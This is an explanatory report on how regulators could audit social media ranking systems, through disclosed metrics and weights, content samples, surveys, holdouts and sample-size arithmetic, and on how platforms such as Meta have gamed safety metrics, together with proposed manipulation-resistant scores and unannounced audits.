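### What are ranking teams rewarded for?

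Technology companies often give each team an objective and a few numerical "key results", which can affect pay. A platform may track thousands of metrics, but these few show what it wants most. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge ranking teams, and argue that a list of only engagement measures should cause alarm.

This check is cheap and needs no sample of users. It would have exposed Facebook's focus on meaningful social interactions in 2018. A company could publish one list of targets and use another, but an auditor could check for this by comparing the published list with performance reviews and bonus documents. Some targets would reveal unlaunched products, so the proposal lets regulators grant confidentiality exceptions.

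Platforms would also publish the formula and time period they use to measure long-term value to users, along with the results for groups such as the 1% of users who use the platform most. Each platform could choose its own measures, which is sensible because a video app and a job site should measure different things, but this makes it difficult to compare companies.

For the ranking model itself, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose all the input data and the relative importance of each weighted signal. A raw weight can mislead because it depends on the units. If a platform starts measuring viewing time in seconds instead of minutes, it can divide the weight by 60 without changing the order of a single video. The proposed correction is

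adjusted weight = raw weight × standard deviation of the signal

The standard deviation measures how much the signal varies from post to post. Suppose a formula gives a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 5. If the predicted probabilities have standard deviations of 0.10 for likes and 0.004 for replies, the adjusted weights are 0.05 and 0.02. The like has more influence on the order of posts, although its raw weight is a tenth of the reply's. X's published weights don't include the standard deviations, so they can't show which action matters most.

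To protect trade secrets, platforms would report only which quarter of the list each weight falls in, along with the overall distribution. The public would learn whether comments were among the most important signals. But if the weight for comments was already in the top quarter, a platform could probably double it without changing the disclosure, so regulators should see the exact numbers. If a neural network produces the score directly, the platform would instead explain how it assigned values to the behaviour it trained the network on.

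### Samples of what people see

Moehring and colleagues propose three continuously updated samples of public posts: the most widely seen, those with the most engagement, and those a user might see in a session of typical length. Outsiders could use them to check a company's claims. For example, if a company said engagement bait had almost disappeared from its platform, but 30 of the 100 most commented-on posts asked for comments, anyone could see the discrepancy.

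These samples are the best of the proposed checks for spotting creators who game the ranking. They could also show popularity loops over time, for example if fewer and fewer accounts supplied the most-viewed posts. Meta's report on widely viewed content on Facebook was an early version. As of March 2025, it listed the top 20 domains, links, pages and posts each quarter, which Moehring and colleagues considered too sparse to be very useful.

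A random sample can easily miss rare harms. If one post in 1,000 promotes self-harm, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of typical sessions would also miss repetitive feeds like those in the TikTok case, which most people never see.

To find those feeds, someone would have to examine the unusual sessions, but privacy is a serious obstacle. A list of 200 videos shown to one person could reveal their town, school and illness even without a name. Moehring and colleagues limit the published samples to public posts that have spread widely, and suggest that lawmakers could give regulators or authorised reviewers access to the rest. A regulator can also create its own accounts. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* describes plans to study what child accounts could see on X in summer and autumn 2026, using accounts and devices that Ofcom manages.

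### Asking users directly

A survey is the only check on the list that needs no cooperation from the platform. A regulator can ask users of every service the same questions, such as whether they saw something that upset them, lost control of their time or regretted using the app, and repeat the survey to look for changes. According to Moehring and colleagues, regulators in the UK and Australia already run such surveys regularly.

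Surveys can expose a poor proxy, for example if regret rises with time spent in the app. In a 2024 Harris Poll, almost half of the Generation Z users surveyed reportedly wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, while far fewer said this about YouTube or Netflix. But that question covers everything about an app, from its feed to the behaviour of classmates, so the answers don't show a regulator what to change.

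A platform's own surveys can be more precise, because it can link each answer to what the person saw. Meta had surveyed minors about experiences such as unwanted sexual advances, but the findings became public only through lawsuits brought by US states. Moehring and colleagues therefore want companies to publish total figures for harm to at-risk groups. These could also cover behaviour, such as how many minors use the app late at night or during school hours.

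### How large does each check have to be?

A common rule gives the number of observations needed in each of two groups, or in each of two survey rounds:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the starting rate and d is the change to detect. With this many observations, a check at the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d.

If 20% of people report a bad experience, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² = 25,600 answers in each group. Detecting changes in rare events takes far more observations.

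| Change to detect | p | d | Observations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% survey rate changes by five points | 0.20 | 0.05 | About 1,000 |
| A 20% survey rate changes by one point | 0.20 | 0.01 | 25,600 |
| A 0.1% exposure rate doubles | 0.0015 (the average of the two rates) | 0.001 | About 24,000 |
| A 0.1% exposure rate changes by a tenth | 0.001 | 0.0001 | About 1.6 million |

A regulator that surveys 2,000 users of an app in each round can detect a change of about 3.6 points. This would reveal a serious decline, but not the effect of an ordinary update. Outside researchers using data donated by volunteers could detect a doubling in exposure to some kinds of harmful post, if the volunteers resembled other users.

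Only the platform can realistically detect a 10% change in rare exposures. The 1.6 million observations must be independent, and 100 views by one person are not, since someone who sees one self-harm video is likely to see another. If each person contributes 100 views and the correlation between those views is 0.05, each group needs about six times as many views, or 9.5 million from 95,000 people. Reviewing even 1.6 million views at ten seconds each would take about 4,400 hours, so the platform would have to use a classifier for most of them and have people check a sample.

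Large platforms can measure average satisfaction in a holdout fairly easily. When the comparison group is much larger than the holdout, the holdout needs only about half the usual number of survey answers, or 12,800. If 2% of people respond, that means holding back updates from 640,000 users, or 1.4% of a platform with 45 million users.

Changes among minors are much harder to detect. If minors make up 5% of that platform's users, there are 2.25 million of them, and a 2% response rate yields 45,000 answers. Even with half of its minors in the holdout, the platform would fall short of the 51,200 answers across both groups needed to detect a one-point change. It could settle for detecting a two-point change, which takes 6,400 answers per group, or try to get more minors to respond. Moehring and colleagues recommend including extra minors and very heavy users in the holdout. By these figures,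 a holdout that only matched the whole population would include too few minors.

Tests are less sensitive at small firms because they have fewer users. A service with 100,000 users and a 2% response rate gets 2,000 answers, so a test that splits its users in half can detect only changes of about five points or more. Requiring a year-long holdout from such a firm would make little sense. A change log, a list of team metrics and a public content sample would cost it much less and would still give a regulator something to inspect.

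### From an alarm to a response

A regulator that watches many measures will get many false alarms. If it checks 50 measures every week, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck, it will get about 130 false alarms a year. Acting only when a measure crosses its limit two weeks in a row would cut that to six or seven, if the errors in different weeks are independent. But a check with an 80% chance of catching a real problem in one week has only a 64% chance of catching it two weeks in a row, and the regulator would respond a week later.

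Holdouts can remove another source of false alarms. After a celebrity's suicide, exposure to posts about self-harm might rise on every platform. If it rises equally in the holdout and among everyone else, the latest updates probably didn't cause the rise, and reversing them won't help. The platform might still need to limit how often the feed repeats the subject.

A workable rule could give the platform a week to repeat the check with a larger sample if minors' exposure to self-harm videos rose by more than 10%. If the second check confirmed the rise, the platform would pause new launches in that feed, use the log to find the changes most likely to have caused it, reverse them, and tell the regulator what happened. The platform could ask to keep a change if reversing it would cause a different harm, which would address Ofcom's concern about acting on a single measure.

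Legislators would have to choose the 10% limit, because a statistical formula can't determine it. They would also face legal constraints that differ by country. In the United States, Moehring and colleagues expect that required content samples and harm figures could conflict with companies' speech rights, so they recommend those mainly for other countries. Their core proposals for the US include holdouts and the disclosure of weights and team metrics, though they don't promise that courts would uphold them.

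### What platforms and regulators have tried

| Check | Problems it can detect | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety metrics in launch tests | Proxy metrics, when a change raises engagement by spreading illegal posts | In the UK code since March 2025 |
| Published A/B test results | Proxy metrics, and teams that game launch decisions | A few voluntary disclosures; routine publication only proposed |
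| Log of ranking changes | None alone, but helps to find the cause of any of the three | In the UK code for tested changes to feeds, but kept inside the company |
| Long holdout | Proxy metrics, and taste loops that develop over months | Companies run them; yearly audited publication only proposed |
| Disclosure of team metrics and weights | Proxy metrics | X has published weights; regular disclosure of team metrics only proposed |
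| Public content samples | Gaming by creators, and popularity loops | Meta published short lists; full samples only proposed |
| User-experience surveys | Proxy metrics | In use by regulators in the UK and Australia |

The creator loop is the largest gap in continuous checks. Content samples could show that cookery lessons were disappearing from a feed, but not whether the ranking had driven their creators away or viewers had lost interest. A research study could find out by guaranteeing a steady audience for a year to randomly chosen creators and comparing what they made with what creators without the guarantee made.

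Effects on health also need a study, because only an experiment that follows real minors can show whether halving the number of self-harm videos they see makes them less likely to hurt themselves. Holdouts also can't show whether people would be better off with a very different feed, or with none, because everyone in them still uses the platform. Researchers would have to assign some people to go without the platform to find out.

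## Can a safety metric stay valid once platforms aim for it?

Suppose a regulator limits minors' exposure to self-harm videos and fines companies that exceed the limit. A company can avoid the fine by showing minors fewer of these videos or by changing which videos the safety metric detects. The second option is often cheaper. Goodhart's law then applies to the safety metric as it does to engagement, except that the platform does the gaming instead of creators or users.

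### A test that Meta learned to pass

The clearest documented case concerns scam ads in Japan. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal documents, describes how Japanese regulators judged Meta's efforts against scams in 2024 by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scam ads there, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

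Within a few months, the team was finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and it found none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan didn't impose the requirement Meta had feared, to verify the identity of every advertiser. Staff then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

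Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading, pointing out that the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions protected some people, but they also made the search results a poor guide to the rest of the platform. If 500 of 10,000 scam ads appear under the regulators' keywords and staff delete only those, regulators will find no scam ads in their searches while 95% of them keep running.

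### What goes into a published exposure score

Meta's main measure of exposure is "prevalence", the estimated share of all content views that show something that breaks its rules. Meta calculates it as a range from labelled samples of views, excluding private messages. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that caught more of this content.

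Meta has long used the prevalence of hate speech to show success. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) presented a fall over three quarters as proof that the company's efforts were working. A score can therefore become a target before any regulator sets a limit.

The score can also change without any change to the feed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in reported nudity on Instagram to better measurement and states that actual views of it did not increase. Rule changes can also affect the score. Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Posts the new policy allows no longer count towards prevalence, however many people see them.

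An outside audit doesn't necessarily solve this problem. According to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY found that Meta had fairly stated the calculation of its figures for the last quarter of 2021. That finding doesn't show whether Meta's definitions cover the harm, and the DSA audits had the same weakness.

### Scoring groups instead of versions

People can label only a small sample of views, so checks on rare harms depend on automated detectors. Regulators may soon rely more on these detectors. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) announces a consultation in spring 2027 on technology that detects a wider range of harms.

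In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson of the University of Bath examine how a platform could exploit a detector. A platform can often choose between versions of the same content, such as one video with two thumbnails or two posts that word the same message differently. If the detector scores one version lower, the platform can show that version and reduce its measured exposure without reducing harm.

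Their remedy requires that, before the test, the auditor publish rules for grouping equivalent versions. The rules list the kinds of change to consider, such as new spellings or captions, and the features that must stay the same. They also specify how people check that two versions mean the same thing and how confident those people must be. One example group contains four sentences that express hatred of women in different words. A sentence that added a threat would belong in a different group.

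A sound metric should keep the same value when the platform replaces one version with another from the same group. Burnat and Davidson call this manipulation invariance. A metric that directly uses the detector's score for each version lacks this property if any two versions in a group get different scores.

The repair, called the semantic envelope, gives every version the highest score in its group. If the detector gives one version of a harmful video 0.95 and another 0.15, both count as 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by switching from one to the other.

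Using the group's average would also prevent this trick, but both versions would then score 0.55, even though the detector had correctly given one of them a high score. The semantic envelope gives every version the highest score in its group. This is the smallest change that gives them all the same score without lowering any, because a lower shared score would reduce the score of the highest-scoring version.

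### Why the repaired score limits harm

In the ideal case, the versions in each group are either all harmful or all harmless, and the auditor has labelled every group correctly. Let H be the share of views that show harmful content, and M the average repaired score over all views. Let α be the lowest repaired score of any harmful group, and assume it is above zero. The proof then takes four steps:

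1. Each harmful view has a repaired score of at least α, and each harmless view has a score of at least zero.
2. The average score is therefore at least α times the harmful share, so M ≥ α × H.
3. Dividing by α gives H ≤ M / α.
4. If the regulator passes only systems whose score is within a budget τ, every system that passes has H ≤ τ / α.

The proof doesn't depend on the platform's goals or how it ranks content, so the limit holds for any mix of the listed versions the platform could show.

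Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful groups. Each harmful group has an original version and an equally harmful altered version that scores lower. Of the harmless items, the table shows only the one worth most to the platform.

| Item | Detector's score | Repaired score | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable harmless item | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
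| Harmful group 1, original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful group 1, altered | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Harmful group 2, original | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Harmful group 2, altered | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Harmful group 3, original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Harmful group 3, altered | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The platform chooses the most valuable mix whose average score is at most 0.20. Under the direct score, it shows only the altered version from group 1, which has the highest value and a score of 0.15. The system passes even though every view is harmful (a true harmful exposure of 1.00).

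Under the repaired score, that version counts as 0.95, so the platform has to mix it with the harmless item. If h is the harmful share of views, the platform can raise h until

0.95 × h + 0.14 × (1 − h) = 0.20

This gives h = 0.06 / 0.81, or about 0.074. The guaranteed ceiling is higher, at 0.20 / 0.85, or about 0.235, because it covers the worst case, in which harmless views score zero and every harmful view scores only 0.85. Averaging within groups would let harmful exposure reach 0.146 and raise the ceiling to 0.421.

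The repair leaves the platform worse off because the average value of a view falls from 0.82 to 0.672, so the platform has a reason to resist this kind of score or to lobby for a higher budget.

Burnat and Davidson repeated the test on 500 randomly generated catalogues. Average harmful exposure was 1.00 under the direct score and 0.116 under the repaired one. Every harmful group in these catalogues had a low-scoring altered version, so the results show how much damage the trick could do but not how often a real platform could use it. They also tested groups from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate speech detectors, using invented scores. The repair reduced harmful exposure in that test from 0.472 to 0.172.

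### Where the guarantee breaks down

No one has tested the repair on a real platform, and the guarantee is limited by the detector's score for the harmful group it handles worst. For example, a detector might give 0.05 to every version of a coded slogan that encourages self-harm. The ceiling would be 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, or 400% of views, which rules nothing out. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a group separately, as uncertified, until the detector improves, but an auditor can do that only after someone has noticed the slogan.

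The guarantee can also be very loose for rare harms. Suppose that 0.1% of views are harmful and the detector gives harmless posts an average score of 0.05. The overall score is then about 0.051, and with α at 0.85 the guarantee is only that harmful views make up less than 6% of all views. To give a useful limit on rare harms, the detector would need to score harmless posts very close to zero.

The auditor's grouping decisions matter too. In a small test, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 split one harmful pair, leaving the altered version in its own group with a score of 0.10. This raised the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 from 0.235 to 2. If the rules are too loose, a news report about a suicide could be grouped with a post encouraging suicide, and the report would count as harmful.

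To allow for such mistakes, Burnat and Davidson add an error term:

H ≤ M / α + Δ

Here Δ is the share of views of versions whose true harm doesn't match their group's label. If α is 0.90 and the auditor can show that Δ is at most 0.18, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 0.222 + 0.18, or about 0.402.

High average agreement between annotators isn't enough to limit Δ. Suppose a group of 20 versions is labelled harmless, but one of them encourages self-harm. The label is right for 95% of the versions, but the platform could show only the harmful one, making every view harmful. The auditor therefore needs an error limit for each version.

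That takes a lot of labelling. Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three annotators per version, which means at least 60 judgements for a group of 20 versions, or about an hour's work at one a minute. But even if all three agree with the label, a standard 95% bound allows an error rate of up to 63%. Lowering that bound to 18% would take at least 16 unanimous judgements per version, or more than five hours for the group.

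The model also doesn't account for new versions created after the auditor publishes the list, or for the platform trying to influence the grouping rules. Both seem likely in practice, because generative AI makes rewording easy and companies routinely lobby over technical standards.

### Samples the company can't predict

Meta could prepare for the Japanese searches because it could guess them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how much harder it is to cheat when a company can't tell which queries belong to an audit. The paper concerns fairness between two groups of people, but its reasoning also applies to exposure. A company that knows the sample only has to improve its results on that sample, but if it doesn't know, the number of changes it needs grows with the size of the pool from which the auditor drew.

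For example, an auditor might draw 100 search terms at random from a pool of 10,000. If the company has cleaned up the results for 100 terms of its own choosing, on average only one of them will be in the auditor's sample.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees every query before answering any. An auditor who sends queries one at a time can also use each answer to choose the next query.

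*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) gives a formal test of whether an audit is manipulation-proof. The auditor considers every model the company could plausibly run that would give the same answers to the audit questions. If the audited measure varies by less than a set margin across all these models, the company gains little by switching between them. The test assumes that the company's model will keep giving the same answers after the audit. That assumption fits poorly with a feed that retrains daily, since its answers may change for honest reasons.

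Unannounced testing has already supported one large case against Meta. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that state agents created accounts posing as children, then documented sexual solicitations and Meta's response. The case led to a $375 million penalty, which Meta plans to appeal. The agents were investigating contact from adults, but similar accounts could record what a feed recommends.

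A platform might recognise test accounts by their devices or unusual behaviour. A regulator could avoid this by sampling real views after the quarter ends, when the platform can no longer change what it showed. The platform would need to deposit its logs with an auditor every day so that it couldn't edit them later.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Independent reviewers would prevent a company from assessing itself, but they also need a definition of harm that is independent of the company's rules. Singapore's police once gave Meta 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules, according to Reuters articles republished in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. An internal presentation described the other 77% as violating the spirit of the policy but not the letter. Outside reviewers who applied the same rules would have missed about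 112 of the 146 scams.

A regulator could have reviewers label the same sample twice, once under the company's rules and once under the legal definition of the harm. When a company changes its rules, reviewers could also keep applying the old ones for a year. Readers could then tell whether a change in the metric came from the feed or only from the new definition.

### Checking the score against what users report

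User surveys are a useful second measure because people may still recognize a harmful post whose caption evades a detector. Meta's published figures put hate speech at about 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. In an internal survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination, according to a complaint by 33 US states that Social Media Today describes. In a court filing quoted by MLex, state attorneys general accused Meta of promoting the view-based kind of measure while suppressing the survey-based kind.

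Both figures could be accurate. If 0.1% of views show hate speech and violations are spread evenly, someone who sees 200 posts has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The survey also covered discrimination that might not break Meta's rules, and Business Insider notes that the complaint gave few details of the method. The survey's conflict with the published figure therefore doesn't prove that the figure was wrong. But someone who saw only the figure could easily underestimate how many people encounter hate speech. The states' trial opened on 18 August 2026 (Mekelburg, 2026, *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta settled with nearly every state that month, so a verdict on this accusation is unlikely.

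User complaints are a weaker check than surveys. Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But according to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an estimated 96% of the about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages it received each week. People who get no response may stop reporting, which would reduce the count even if scams were as common as before. A regulator could test the reporting system by reporting known scams and counting how many the company removes.

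Regulators should also compare results across countries. After Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers, its digital ministry said that the rate of investment scam ads had fallen by 96%. But Interaksyon reports that, according to Meta's internal analyses, its systems showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead. Taiwan's figure may be correct, but it overstates the reduction in harm worldwide.

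### Is secrecy compatible with fair regulation?

Each safeguard makes it harder to compare scores or to know in advance what the law requires.

| Safeguard | Cost to comparability | Cost to legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired group scores | Scores can change when the auditor adds a version or redraws a group | A company may face a penalty over a grouping it disputes |
| Several unlike metrics | Views and survey answers have different units | The law must state which metric counts when they disagree |
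| Unannounced samples | Results vary by chance from one sample to the next | A company can't check its exact result beforehand |
| Independent labelling | New figures may not match the company's older ones | Reviewers may read a rule differently from the company |
| Rotating measures | Each measure has gaps | A company learns late which measure applies |
| Checks against user reports | Some platforms make reporting easier than others | Organised campaigns can inflate the count |

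Rotation makes results the hardest to compare over time. If a regulator picks one of ten measures at random each quarter, each measure will appear on average only about once every two and a half years. Keeping two or three measures permanent and rotating the rest would preserve some trends. When a new measure replaces an old one, the regulator should run both for a few quarters to see how they relate.

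A regulator can fairly keep its test sample secret if it discloses the standard. A company needs to know what counts as harm, where the limit is and which measures the regulator might use, but not which accounts, posts or dates the regulator will check. After the test, the regulator should give the company the sample and its labels, and time to dispute them before any penalty. Ofcom follows part of this approach in its study of child accounts on X by announcing the purpose and season in advance.

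The repaired score suits this arrangement because its proof assumes the platform knows the groups and the formula. The regulator could still withhold some newly worded versions, test whether the detector recognises them, and then publish them.

When publication is voluntary, the risk of a deception claim can give companies a reason to publish less. The attorneys general said that their deception claims don't impose a duty to disclose. On that view, a company risks liability for publishing a misleading safety figure but not for publishing none. Meta now publishes its enforcement report twice a year instead of four times, although it still breaks the data down by quarter and there is no evidence that the lawsuits caused the change. A law requiring every large platform to publish the same figures would remove the advantage of staying silent.
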